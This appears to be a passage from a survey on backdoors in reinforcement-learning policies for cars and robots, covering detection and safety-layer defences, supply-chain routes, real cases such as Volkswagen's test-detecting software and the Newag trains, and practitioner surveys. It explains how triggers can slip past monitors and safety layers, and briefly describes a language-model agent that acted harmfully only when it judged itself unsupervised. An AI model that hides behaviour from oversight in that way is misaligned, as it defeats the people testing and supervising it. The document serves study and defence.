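These methods suit triggers made of other cars' movements, which a search over images would never find. The number of possible sequences makes the search difficult. If one car chooses among five manoeuvres at each of ten steps, there are nearly 10 million sequences, and with two cars about 95 trillion. The searcher also has to decide what counts as a backdoor. *Plan2Cleanse* treats any sequence that leads to low returns as a valid trigger, but a reckless driver can also make a clean policy crash.

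BIRD (2023) and SHINE (2024) also apply the same approach to single agents. They reconstruct a trigger and fine-tune the policy to ignore it. Neither method requires advance information about the type of attack. Yu and colleagues object that BIRD, SHINE and *PolicyCleanse* all rely on abnormal rewards. This is a serious weakness for safe RL, because Guo and colleagues' backdoored robots earned more reward when triggered, so a search for low reward would miss the trigger. A defender could search for high cost instead, provided the simulator records cost correctly.

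### Monitoring the policy's actions

Yu and colleagues ignore both the trigger and the reward. Their method, BehaviorGuard, compares the probability the policy gives each action with what is normal for that action. At step $t$, it computes a drift score,

$$D_t=\frac12\sum_{k}\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2 ,$$

where $p_{t,k}$ is the probability of action $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are its average and standard deviation in clean runs. If a policy normally gives hard left a probability of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a jump to 0.30 adds 8 to the score. When the score has been too high for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard begins to replace actions, each with a probability of one half, by the action that was most common at the same point in clean runs.

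Yu and colleagues compared it with the other defences. The table gives average scores in two Atari games over 1,000 rounds and the total time each defence took to prepare and run in their timing test.

| Defence | Breakout, no trigger | Breakout, trigger | Space Invaders, no trigger | Space Invaders, trigger | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 445.3 | 33.1 | 722.2 | 114.1 | 14 minutes |
| Bharti and colleagues | 212.2 | 220.7 | 281.8 | 428.9 | 2.2 hours |
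| BIRD | 478.2 | 404.0 | 626.3 | 653.2 | 1.3 hours |
| SHINE | 505.5 | 570.9 | 880.1 | 951.5 | 6.8 hours |
| BehaviorGuard | 465.2 | 517.8 | 775.1 | 783.2 | 35 minutes |

The defence backed by a proof performed worst. It nearly eliminated the trigger's effect on the policy in Breakout, but it halved the score in ordinary play, presumably because it removed useful detail along with anything suspicious. It also made the policy more than five times slower to run, which could rule it out for a vehicle that has to react in a fraction of a second.

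SHINE scored highest in these two games, but both search-based methods did worse against subtler attacks. Yu and colleagues measure recovery as the share of lost performance that a defence restores, with 1 meaning all of it. When the attacker kept the tampered rewards within normal bounds, BIRD's recovery fell from 0.88 to 0.64 and SHINE's from 1.07 to 0.72, while BehaviorGuard's stayed above 1. Triggers spread over several steps also reduced BIRD's and SHINE's recovery, though by less. The team that built BehaviorGuard made these comparisons, so an outside group should repeat them before anyone relies on the ranking.

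Yu and colleagues' central claim, that a backdoor inevitably shifts the policy's actions even when no trigger is present, is open to doubt. They measured such shifts in the attacks they tried, but the *SleeperNets* theorems show that the best backdoored policy need not have any. The shift may be a side effect of imperfect training that a more careful attacker could reduce, and they leave attackers who deliberately minimize it to future work. In contests between agents, the backdoor made the drift scores unusually uniform instead of unusually scattered, so a defender also has to know which kind of abnormality to look for.

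The repair would be dangerous on a road. In Atari, the usual action at step 400 may be a reasonable substitute for a suspicious one. But if a car had turned left 20 seconds into most of its clean runs, the repair would replace a suspicious action at that point with a left turn, even if there was no junction. A maker could keep the detector and substitute something safer, such as a controlled stop. Waiting for five suspicious steps is a smaller problem. At 20 decisions a second, the delay is a quarter of a second, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 3.5 metres.

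### Changes to ordinary training

Engineers often adjust RL training to keep the network able to learn, and some of these adjustments affect backdoors by accident. *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied seven such adjustments, alone and in combination, in 14,664 training cases on simple control tasks and simulated robots. The effects were modest when the attacker planted the backdoor during the original training, but larger when the attacker took a finished policy and trained it further.

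Six of the seven methods weakened backdoors to some degree in that second situation, but they often greatly reduced clean performance. Weight clipping, which caps the size of each weight, cut the attack success rate by an average of 17.5 per cent and clean performance by 20.2 per cent. Ma and colleagues found that the backdoor depended on only a few large weights, so clipping damaged it, but clipping also damaged connections that the ordinary task needed. The benefits of the protective methods did not add up when they were combined.

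The seventh method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), strengthened the backdoor. SAM steers training towards solutions that still work when the weights change slightly, and it made the backdoor resilient to such changes too. On the simulated robots, the attack success rate rose from 17.8 to 32.6 per cent. This rate measures how closely the policy follows the attacker's target action, not whether the robot crashes. Clean performance also improved, so an engineer who compared only that measure would have chosen SAM.

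Ma and colleagues suggest wide swings in sharpness as a new warning sign of a backdoor. Sharpness measures how steeply a network's error rises when its weights change, and its range was more than seven times as wide when someone was planting a backdoor. A company that trains its own policy could watch for such swings. However, normal sharpness varies greatly between tasks, and other causes of sudden changes are poorly understood. SAM, the training method that helps the backdoor most, also reduces these swings, so it would hide the backdoor from this test.

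### When the simulator is the attacker's

Nearly all these defences need a trustworthy record of normal behaviour, such as the ordinary observations that Bharti and colleagues' method requires or the clean runs that BehaviorGuard requires. The attack by Rathbun and colleagues leaves the client without such a record, because the client trains the policy and collects all its data in the attacker's simulator, which occasionally shows the trigger.

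If the client estimates the range of ordinary observations in the simulator that taught the backdoor, that range may include the trigger, and the filter would let it through. The averages for normal actions may also include triggered steps, and fine-tuning in the same simulator can teach the backdoor again. The sharpness test has no baseline, since the client has never seen the same policy trained cleanly. Its warning sign also might not appear, because Ma and colleagues tested attacks that alter rewards, which this one does not.

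Data from the real machine would solve part of the problem, because an attacker who controls only the simulator cannot place a trigger, such as a piece of foam, in the client's laboratory. In their timing test, Yu and colleagues calibrated BehaviorGuard on 1,000 episodes of up to 2,000 steps. A robot that takes ten steps a second would need up to 56 hours of driving to match that, which is tedious but feasible. These runs would show how the suspect policy behaves without the trigger, so a monitor could detect departures from that behaviour. They would not show whether the policy's ordinary behaviour already differs from a clean policy's. A clean policy for comparison could come from a second simulator made by an unrelated supplier, as long as the same attacker had not compromised both simulators.

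### Whether a safety layer makes detection unnecessary

An engineer might reply that nobody needs to find the backdoor if an independent safety layer blocks the dangerous action. RL researchers call one version of this idea shielding. Let $\mathcal S_{\text{safe}}$ be the set of states from which a fallback manoeuvre $b$, such as braking in lane, can still prevent a collision, and let $F(s,a)$ be all the states that might follow if the machine takes action $a$ in state $s$. The layer then executes

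$$\tilde a_t=\begin{cases}a_t & \text{if } F(s_t,a_t)\subseteq\mathcal S_{\text{safe}},\\ b(s_t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the machine starts in a safe state, it stays in one, because either the policy's action or the fallback keeps it there. This guarantee does not depend on what the policy does, so it holds even if the policy has a backdoor that provably no efficient test can detect, and no detector offers a comparable guarantee.

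The layer protects best against a visible collision course, such as the one in Wang and colleagues' insurance attack. It should also stop a policy that steers towards a wall or a parked car, provided the layer checks steering as well as the gap ahead. Suppose two cars approach each other, each travelling at 80 kilometres an hour, and one swerves across the centre line when they are 40 metres apart. They will meet in 0.9 seconds. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared slows a car by only about 23 kilometres an hour in that time, so the layer has to block the swerve itself.

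The guarantee depends on the layer having the correct state and predicting what other road users might do. If the layer takes its list of obstacles from the same camera network as the policy, a backdoor in that network can cause both to miss an obstacle. Separate sensors and software from a different supplier make this less likely, but they cost money, and when the two systems give different results, the second will sometimes be wrong.

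In a test by Huang and colleagues, a robot drove into an obstacle with its collision avoidance switched on, which is evidence that such a layer can fail to prevent collisions. The attacker's other three options were to make the robot turn left, turn right or stop, and a collision monitor would not be expected to prevent any of these on open floor.

Needless braking shows the gap more clearly. Suppose a car at 100 kilometres an hour brakes at 7 metres per second squared on an empty road, with another car 28 metres behind. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard. By then the front car is slower by

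$$7\times1.5=10.5\text{ metres per second},$$

and the following car hits it about two seconds later, with a speed difference of nearly 40 kilometres an hour. A monitor in the front car that watches the road ahead would find nothing wrong at any point, since braking only increases the distance to whatever is in front. An attacker could plant this behaviour, as Chen and colleagues did in simulation.

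The kind of congestion that Wang and colleagues caused is even harder to block, because each action may be harmless on its own. A safety layer would need a rule about traffic flow as well as the safety of individual cars. Wrong but lawful manoeuvres are hard to block for a similar reason. A delivery robot that takes a parcel to the wrong building, or a car that pulls over and waits, breaks no rule about distance or speed.

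An attacker might even use the layer to cause harm. If the triggered policy steers towards a barrier, the layer prevents that crash by braking hard, but the driver behind may then hit the vehicle. That is usually better than hitting the barrier.

Designers could add a rule against hard braking when the monitor finds no obstacle ahead. This would stop the simplest braking attack, but it would also overrule a policy that had correctly detected a child the monitor missed. A compromise is to limit how hard the car can brake when the monitor finds no obstacle and traffic is close behind. A stricter limit would reduce the risk of being hit from behind when the car brakes for no reason, but it would lengthen the stopping distance when the monitor has missed a real obstacle.

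## Deployed vehicles and robots: exposure and known cases

The danger outside the laboratory depends on how many deployed machines run a policy trained by RL and on what that policy controls. Makers often announce that they use RL without saying which software version contains it, so outsiders cannot count these machines. The announcements do show that makers use RL for very different tasks in different machines.

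### Where makers use reinforcement learning

RL has the most direct control in walking robots. Unitree Robotics, a Chinese maker of four-legged and humanoid robots, publishes code that customers can use to train a walking policy for its G1 humanoid. The policy receives the robot's tilt, rotation, joint positions, joint speeds and commanded walking speed, and it sets target positions for the leg joints many times a second. These targets pass through only a simple controller at each joint before reaching the motors. Agility Robotics, whose two-legged Digit robot carries containers in warehouses, said in 2025 that it had trained a small network in simulation to control the robot's whole body.

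Boston Dynamics gives RL a smaller role in Spot, its four-legged inspection robot. In 2024, the company described a control system in which a conventional program plans each movement by predicting the physics, and a learned policy adjusts the program's settings. A backdoor could cause the policy to choose bad settings but could not command a leg directly.

Carmakers mostly describe RL as a way to improve a driving model in simulation. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, said in December 2025 that its model receives rewards and penalties in a simulator, and that a separate check in the car examines the model's proposed path. Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, said in 2025 that it trained its driver-assistance model first by imitation and then by RL in simulated traffic. Both models learn by trial and error in the simulator, and the car on the road runs the finished network.

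Using RL only for refinement does not remove the risk. The finished network still chooses the car's path, and an attacker could plant a backdoor during the imitation stage, the RL stage or a later round of training. The robot arm in *AttackVLA* learned from demonstrations without rewards, and it still carried a working backdoor. The training method determines which attacks are possible, but the potential harm depends more on what the network controls and what can override it.

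One safeguard against a backdoored driving system is a human driver who can override it. Demontis and colleagues use the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale of driving automation, which runs from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. At level 4, it drives itself within a limited area, with nobody ready to take over. A driver who is paying attention might correct a slow drift out of lane, though probably not a sudden swerve, while a robotaxi passenger can do little about either.

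Learned software in warehouses and drones is not always RL. For example, Amazon trained its DeepFleet models, introduced in 2025 to manage warehouse robot traffic, to predict robot movements from recordings of the fleet. The best-documented RL drones are racers. In April 2025, a team from Delft University of Technology won a race against human champions in Abu Dhabi with an RL-trained network that commanded the motors directly. The win shows that RL can fly a real drone very well, but it isn't evidence that delivery or inspection drones use RL.

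A policy can only respond to a trigger that reaches its inputs. The G1 walking policy receives no camera images, so a piece of foam or a printed patch would have no effect on it. A trigger would have to be in an input it does receive, such as an unusual joint position or walking command. A car's driving model receives far more information about its surroundings, which gives an attacker many more possible triggers.

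In 2021 Demontis and colleagues knew of no research on the security of RL in a car's control stage, which carries out movements that another component has planned. Walking robots now use RL for much the same job. Most published driving attacks target planning, so they provide little evidence about the policies that control a machine most directly.

### From the simulator to the fleet update

Unitree's published code also shows how many outside parts can go into one policy. The customer trains the policy in Nvidia's Isaac Gym simulator, using a learning library that began at ETH Zurich, then tests it in MuJoCo, a simulator that Google DeepMind maintains, before loading it onto the robot. Unitree also supplies ready-trained policies. The company may train its factory policies differently, but any maker that uses standard tools depends on outsiders in a similar way.

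The second simulator is meant to catch policies that rely on quirks of the first, but an ordinary walking test in it is unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger.

Rathbun and colleagues' experiments show what a dishonest simulator supplier could do. Attackers have already tampered with the libraries used alongside simulators. In December 2022, someone placed a malicious package among the components of PyTorch, the machine-learning library that Unitree's code relies on. Over five days at the end of that month, people who installed PyTorch's experimental version for Linux also received the package, which copied files from their computers and sent them to the attacker. It did not tamper with any policy, but a program that can read a training machine's files may also be able to change them, and many published RL attacks assume that kind of access.

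Attackers can also use pretrained models. Reese and colleagues describe model files, hosted on a sharing site, that ran malicious code. These files needed no hidden trigger because some file formats let a model run code as soon as someone opens it. For a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers published a tampered language model under a name that users could easily mistake for a trusted supplier's. A robotics company that downloads a vision or language model as the starting point for a policy faces both risks. Safer file formats can stop malicious code from running when a model is opened, but they can't detect a backdoor in the weights.

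Training data can change after a developer has decided to trust it. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses whose domains can expire. Reese and colleagues report a 2023 security talk on how an attacker could buy an expired domain and put altered images there. This threatens models trained on web images more than policies trained on recordings from a maker's own cars. A driving model may learn from both kinds of data if its maker starts with a general vision model and then trains it on those recordings.

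Companies also rent computers for training and store their models on other companies' servers. Researchers at the security firm Wiz gained access to private AI files of customers of the software company SAP. They found similar weaknesses at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where poor separation between customers exposed private models. Reese and colleagues say that such faults could let an intruder alter a model. Training in-house removes the risk from other customers, but an intruder can still break into a company's own network.

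Insiders can tamper with a system without having to break in. Reese and colleagues cite a report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, sabotaged the training of a model by changing code without permission. Little is known about that case, and it apparently did not involve a hidden trigger. Most of the other insider cases they cite concern theft, including one in which former Tesla engineers were accused of taking Autopilot code to a new employer. The engineers' access to the code is relevant to the risk of backdoors, but copying code is much easier than planting behaviour that survives further training and testing.

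Carmakers already send software updates to cars they have sold, so one tampered policy could reach a whole fleet. NIST's *CVE-2026-1442 Detail* (2026) records a flaw in how the robot maker Unitree protected its updates. According to the entry, which comes from the security group Austin Hackers Anonymous, an attacker could obtain the material needed to alter an update so that the robot would still trust it. The flaw appeared to affect every model that Unitree sold in February 2026, but at that time there was no publicly known way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge.

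In September 2025, researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre made public a flaw they had found that let attackers take over Unitree robots without using an update. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes how an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of several four-legged and humanoid models. An infected robot could then search for others nearby and infect them. The researchers published only a harmless demonstration that restarted the robot. Nine days after they went public, Unitree said it had finished most of the repairs and would release them soon.

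Someone with complete control of a robot could replace its policy file. The new file could remain on the robot even if the maker later closes the security hole that gave them access, unless the repair also replaces the file.

Makers can defend against tampering with the policy file by signing it digitally and having the robot refuse any file without a valid signature. The signature shows only that the file has not changed since the maker approved it. If someone had already planted a backdoor in the simulator or the pretrained model, the maker would sign a backdoored policy, and the robot would accept it.

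### Has anyone found one in use?

Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". They meant AI models in general, which include RL policies. Most publicly known poisoning cases were academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. Tests of the TrojAI detectors on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attack on a widely used system. There is therefore no confirmed case to compare with the experiments, although Reese and colleagues warn against treating the lack of cases as a guarantee of safety.

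How reassuring the lack of a case is depends on how likely a real backdoor would be to come to light. Let $B$ mean that at least one deployed policy has a backdoor, and let $d$ be the probability that, if so, someone would have found it and said so publicly. Hearing nothing then changes the odds to

$$\frac{P(B\mid\text{no report})}{P(\text{not }B\mid\text{no report})}=(1-d)\,\frac{P(B)}{P(\text{not }B)} .$$

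If 90 per cent of backdoors came to light, silence would cut the odds to a tenth. But several things have to happen before the public hears of one. Suppose there is an even chance that the attacker has used the backdoor by now, an even chance that the machine recorded what it sensed, a one in five chance that an investigator suspects the policy, and an even chance that the company publishes the result. Then

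$$d=0.5\times0.5\times0.2\times0.5=0.025,$$

and silence lowers the odds by only 2.5 per cent. These four numbers are guesses, and someone who thinks that investigators are more thorough should use higher ones. Even if every number were 0.7, $d$ would be only 0.24.

The formula gives no reason to think backdoors are more likely than before. The reports would be the same whether backdoors were absent or very well hidden, so someone who already thought the danger remote has no reason to change their mind. The repository tests are slight evidence that backdoors are rare, and would be stronger evidence if the detectors worked reliably across different kinds of model.

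Investigators often lack the means to find a backdoor after a crash. To test for a trigger, they could feed the recorded camera images back into the policy with an object removed and see whether the policy still chooses the same action. This requires a recording of everything the policy received and the exact version that was running, which a later update may have overwritten. Even if removing the object changes the action, the cause could be a natural Trojan, a similar weakness that arises in training without an attacker. The company might then repair the fault and report a perception error without learning whether someone had planted it.

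There are some real cases of hidden behaviour in conventional software. In all the examples below, the maker of the machine was the suspect, whereas research on RL backdoors usually treats the maker as the victim of a dishonest supplier. A maker controls the training, tests and updates, so it doesn't face most of the limits that make attacks difficult for an outsider.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

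In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The software checked signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The pollution controls worked fully only when these signs matched a laboratory test, so a car that met the legal limit in the test could emit up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxide on the road. Volkswagen admitted using the software, which it said was in about 11 million cars worldwide, and pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

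Volkswagen wanted to sell cars as clean diesels without the costs and compromises of making them clean in everyday driving. Unlike most attackers in RL experiments, it did not want to injure a particular person or crash a car at a chosen moment. A company with a similar commercial motive might want a policy that drives very cautiously in a regulator's test and faster for customers.

The software stayed hidden for years, even though hundreds of thousands of the cars were on American roads. The official test followed a fixed, published schedule on rollers in a laboratory, so the software could easily detect it. Engineers from West Virginia University discovered the excess pollution by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that two Volkswagen cars far exceeded the limit, while a BMW generally stayed within it. Volkswagen first blamed technical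 faults and recalled cars to fix them. It admitted using the software more than a year later, after regulators had threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

Unlike a typical backdoor, which causes bad behaviour only in rare situations, this software behaved properly during the test and badly almost everywhere else. In the notation of safe RL, nearly every state on the road was a triggered state, so a single drive with the right instruments could expose the fault. Testing in ordinary use, which worked against Volkswagen, would therefore catch a policy that has learned to recognise tests, but would do little against one triggered by a rare object.

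A learned policy could plausibly detect a test and behave differently during it, as the Volkswagen software did, because simulated images look different from real ones and a test track has no ordinary traffic. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which a language-model agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer, checked whether a person was supervising it before it did anything harmful. One sign that nobody was supervising was a setting that let the agent act without asking for confirmation. The harmful behavior was triggered when the agent seemed to be unsupervised, so a closely watched test would not have set it off. Nobody has shown this in a learned policy that controls a vehicle, but regulators could reduce the risk by testing cars in ordinary traffic without telling the maker when or where.

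Intent was easier to prove from Volkswagen's ordinary software than it would have been from a neural network. Researchers from Germany and the United States found code in copies of the company's engine software that checked whether the car was undergoing an emissions test, partly by comparing the distance driven over time with the official test schedule. An engineer who had written such a check could hardly call it a coincidence. If a learned policy had come to recognise the test during training, the rule would be spread across its weights, and the maker could say, perhaps truthfully, that training had produced it by accident.

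### The Newag trains

The overhaul of eleven trains in south-western Poland led to a dispute over hidden software that was still in court in 2026. BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) reports the researchers' side. Lower Silesian Railways needed an overhaul of its Impuls trains, built by the Polish company Newag. An independent workshop, SPS, won the contract with a bid of about $5.5 million, roughly $750,000 below Newag's. SPS reassembled the first train according to the 20,000-page manual, and the train's computer reported that it was ready to run, but neither that train nor the next one would move.

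SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers. They compared memory copied from the computers of trains that ran and trains that didn't. The work was slow because almost every train had a different software version. But they found some values that were set in one train and zero in another. By changing these values, they got a train to start less than an hour before representatives arrived from the railway, which had been about to end the contract.

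According to BadCyber, months of further analysis uncovered several conditions that could stop a train. One applied when a train had spent at least ten days at certain workshops, which the software recognised by their coordinates. One of these areas, at rival manufacturer PESA's site in Bydgoszcz, measured about 40 by 550 metres. Another condition locked a train after someone replaced a component, and one train's software was set to cause a breakdown after a million kilometres. The team analysed 29 trains and found behaviour missing from the official instructions in 24.

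On one train, the software reported a failed compressor whenever the day $d$, month $m$ and year $y$ met all of these conditions:

$$d\ge21,\qquad m\ge11,\qquad y\ge2021 .$$

The programmer presumably meant any date from 21 November 2021 onwards. But the rule also requires the day of the month to be at least 21, so it is true only from 21 to 30 November and from 21 to 31 December, or 21 days a year. The train was in a workshop during the first of these periods and returned to service in January 2022, when the rule was false again. It worked until 21 November 2022, then failed to run, although mechanics found nothing wrong with the compressor. A tester who checked the train in spring or summer would not have seen the fault.

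Newag says that the alleged actions never took place, according to wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki*. The company says it commissioned an audit by an expert from a scientific institution, who did not confirm that the mechanisms existed. It also says it told the authorities about suspected unauthorised changes to the trains' software before the researchers went public. Newag has asked the Polish parliament to lift the immunity of a member who repeated the allegations, so that it can take her to court.

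The researchers' lawyer gives a different account in Dziennik Gazeta Prawna's *Newag pozywa Dragon Sector za zhakowanie swych pociągów*. He says that the accounting firm Deloitte monitored some of the copying, and that trains sent back to Newag returned with changed code. If copies from immediately before and after such a visit do differ, it is hard to see who else could have made the change. But he represents the defendants, and Newag paid for the audit that cleared it, so a court-appointed expert with all the copies would be more convincing than either.

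Since the findings appeared, Newag has sued SPS and members of Dragon Sector in two courts, seeking more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026). The claims include copyright infringement, unfair competition and damage to the company's reputation. Poland's competition office has opened an inquiry into Newag's business practices.

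If the researchers are right, the motive was to win repair work, and an ordinary business event, a visit to the wrong workshop, triggered the lock. Nobody had to place an object beside the track or send the train a signal. A maker could give a learned policy a similar trigger if the policy received the machine's location, age or service history. The G1 walking policy receives none of these, but other software on a robot often does, and a lock written there in ordinary code would be easier to build and more reliable. The main reason to put the lock in the policy instead would be to hide it from people who read the code.

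Dragon Sector's method would be much less useful on a policy. It relies on two trains with the same design having nearly the same software, so that an unexplained difference stands out, but two policies trained for the same job from different random starting points can differ in nearly all their weights and still behave alike. An investigator with an earlier approved copy of the same policy could tell that someone had changed it, but not what the change did.

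The pattern of failures also helped expose the lock. Several trains stopped running after independent workshops serviced them, the railway had to shorten its timetable, and newspapers covered the problem. SPS owed more than 1,000 dollars in penalties for each day that a train stood idle, so it had a strong reason to pay for an investigation. An attacker who triggered a car's backdoor once would leave one unexplained crash and no pattern to investigate.

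### Undocumented remote access in robots

Security researchers also use the word backdoor for a hidden way for an outsider to log in to a machine or give it commands. Makris and Finisterre found one in Unitree's Go1, a robot dog that sells for less than $4,000 in the United States. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) describes a program that starts when the robot does and can link it to a remote-access service. The documentation did not mention the program, and owners could not choose whether to use it.

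SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* describes a backdoor that let anyone with the right access key look through the cameras of a robot connected to an online service. If the owner had kept the factory password, the intruder could also take full control. The article reports that 1,919 devices had connected to the service at some point, although only two were still active when the researchers looked. Robots at several American universities, including MIT and Princeton, could have been vulnerable at some time. The researchers tested the flaw on each other's robots and did not claim that anyone had used it for harm.

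Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) calls the flaw critical, but AHA! gave it a tentative score of 6.1 out of 10, which counts as medium, partly because an attacker needed the key. Unitree cancelled that key after the disclosure but could issue another, so AHA! advised owners to disable the program.

Nobody has established why the program was there. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called it an intentional breach of national security. Makris told Axios that it might have been "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". The robot also contained remains of an older program for the same purpose, which could equally indicate an unfinished feature or a long-standing plan. In its response, Unitree did not deny that the program had been on the robots. It said that hackers had obtained the key illegally, that such services were common in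 robots and that it had shut this one down.

A similar disagreement followed over Unitree's newer G1 humanoid. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, report that the robot sent information from its sensors and software to outside servers every 300 seconds without telling the operator. They also call its security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. The lead author founded a robot security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. According to Pandaily, Unitree answered that its robots work offline by default and need the user's permission to connect, and that connected robots send only basic data, such as serial numbers and the condition of the machine. Both sides agree that a connected robot sends out some data, but they disagree about what it contains and whether the user has properly consented.

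These cases show that robots can reach customers with undisclosed functions, and that finding such a function does not reveal why it is there. Intent would be even harder to establish for a learned policy, because a trigger-like weakness may exist without anyone having planted it. A remote-access program, by contrast, has a name, a start-up command and a server it connects to, and somebody must have installed it.

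The researchers could also find the Go1's program because it ran as a separate process and used the network. A backdoored policy can work without doing either. It can be stored in the file where the owner expects to find a policy, be triggered by something the robot's sensors detect, and send no data. Disconnecting the robot from the internet and blocking every remote connection would have closed off the Go1's hidden access, but a backdoored policy would still respond to its trigger.

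## What practitioners expect attackers to do

No one has confirmed a backdoor in a deployed policy, so companies have to judge for themselves how likely one is. Surveys of people who build and secure machine-learning systems give some idea of how they judge this, but the answers depend on how researchers ask. Respondents who choose from a list of attacks on machine learning often pick poisoning, while respondents without a list talk more about data leaks and ordinary security.

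Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. They went through eleven attacks and asked which would affect the organisation most. Ten chose poisoning and four chose a backdoored model. Nobody chose a supply-chain attack, but the paper cites the same work as its example of both a supply-chain attack and a backdoored model, so respondents may not have seen much difference between the two. The counts for all the attacks add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.

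Respondents who chose an attack from a list did not necessarily plan to spend money on defending against it, and only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst worried most about targeted phishing emails and malware, and said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". The sample included ten cybersecurity firms and five healthcare organisations, but no maker of vehicles or robots.

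Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, starting with an open question about their most pressing security challenges. Practitioners mentioned poisoning seven times and ordinary security problems, such as access control, 35 times. Only 17.2 per cent thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was likely, while 49.6 per cent thought it unlikely. Those who dismissed poisoning mostly said no outsider could reach their training data or nobody would have a reason to try.

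Five respondents described attacks on machine learning that they had come across. In one case, a partner company's employees were labelling training data for a system they feared would replace them, and they stalled or sabotaged the work. They had the access and motive to plant a backdoor, though they planted no hidden trigger. In two other cases, autonomous vehicles misread images and planned dangerous paths, but the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose.

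### Who can reach the training data

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), a later survey, asked 271 practitioners about their working arrangements as well as their fears between April and July 2023. Third parties could access the training data in 6.6 per cent of cases. In 4.7 per cent, or about 13 cases, they could also feed inputs to the finished model, which an attacker must do to set off a backdoor. An attacker can nearly always do this to a vehicle on a public road, because anyone can put an object in front of its cameras, so the 6.6 per cent figure is more relevant to driving.

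A much larger share, 48.1 per cent, took models from third parties and trained them further. An attacker can tamper with such a model before the company downloads it, so the company may have a backdoored model even if it is right that no outsider can reach its training data.

The survey also suggests that many researchers assume attackers can tamper with more training data than is realistic. In 20 of the 32 backdoor papers that Grosse and colleagues compared with the survey answers, the attacks tampered with 10 to 30 per cent of the training data. Fewer than 11 per cent of respondents took that share of their data from public sources. Chen and colleagues' attack on simulated driving is in the same range, with 10 per cent of the recordings poisoned.

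About 25 of the 271 respondents worked for carmakers or their suppliers, too few for a useful separate estimate. RL users are even scarcer, with about nine in the 2022 survey. Even if none of those nine had ever encountered an attack, the true share of RL users who had could be as high as 28 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), some recruited at a 2023 conference, and only one had worked with RL. By contrast, Demontis and colleagues had already reviewed more than 50 papers on attacking and defending RL in 2021.

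### Vehicles and robots

Industry surveys of vehicle security cover broader threats. In Open Road Law Blog's *2026 Automotive Trends Report* (2026), 50 per cent of respondents named ransomware as a top challenge and 44 per cent were concerned about AI-driven cyberattacks. The second figure refers to attackers who use AI, for example against the systems that send updates to cars, and not to tampering with a driving model. The 2025 edition, Dykema's *Data Privacy and Security*, let respondents select up to three threats, so a low score may only mean that three other problems seemed more urgent.

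*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) reports a survey of 52 people who use ROS, a popular set of free robot software. Security audits took place in only 26 per cent of cases. The survey was one of a series run between 2019 and 2021, so practice may have improved since. But a company that doesn't audit its ordinary software is unlikely to inspect a policy's weights.

Some experts rate poisoning highly. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) gives poisoning of a car's decision model a score of 3.8, against 3 for faking a sensor's identity. Each score is the average of five ratings that the paper's authors chose. Both threats are rated equally easy to exploit, and most of the gap comes from the number of people affected, so the higher score reflects a judgement about harm more than about what an attacker is likely to try.

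Upstream Security, which sells protection for connected vehicles, has warned of new attack routes through AI, according to Techtime's *Model Poisoning and AI Manipulation* (2026). Upstream counted 494 publicly reported vehicle security incidents in 2025 and, according to WardsAuto, found that ransomware was the fastest-growing threat. Ransomware is easier to count than backdoors because its victims know they have been attacked.

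### Why surveys cannot count hidden attacks

Surveys can establish what companies worry about, who can reach their data and where their models come from. They are much worse at measuring how often a concealed attack happens. Let $s$ be the share of respondents whose model has a backdoor, $d$ the chance that such a respondent has noticed it, and $f$ the chance that anyone else blames an attacker for an ordinary fault. The share who report a backdoor is then

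$$r = ds + f(1-s).$$

Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, 5 per cent of the affected companies have noticed, and 1 per cent of the unaffected companies raise a false alarm. Then $r$ is 1.04 per cent, and about 95 per cent of the reports are wrong. If the number of real backdoors doubled, $r$ would rise only to 1.08 per cent, a change too small for a survey of a few hundred people to detect.

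These numbers are invented, but the two doubtful vehicle cases suggest that reports can be mistaken. Grosse and colleagues also made up a threat to test how respondents would react, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it well below the genuine attacks, but some still reported high concern.

### The case for a cheaper attack

Many security specialists doubt that attackers will bother with sophisticated methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) make the fullest case for this view in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Much of the research literature relies on gradients, which an attacker can use to work out how to change an input to shift a model's output as much as possible. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no sign that a real attacker had used gradients.

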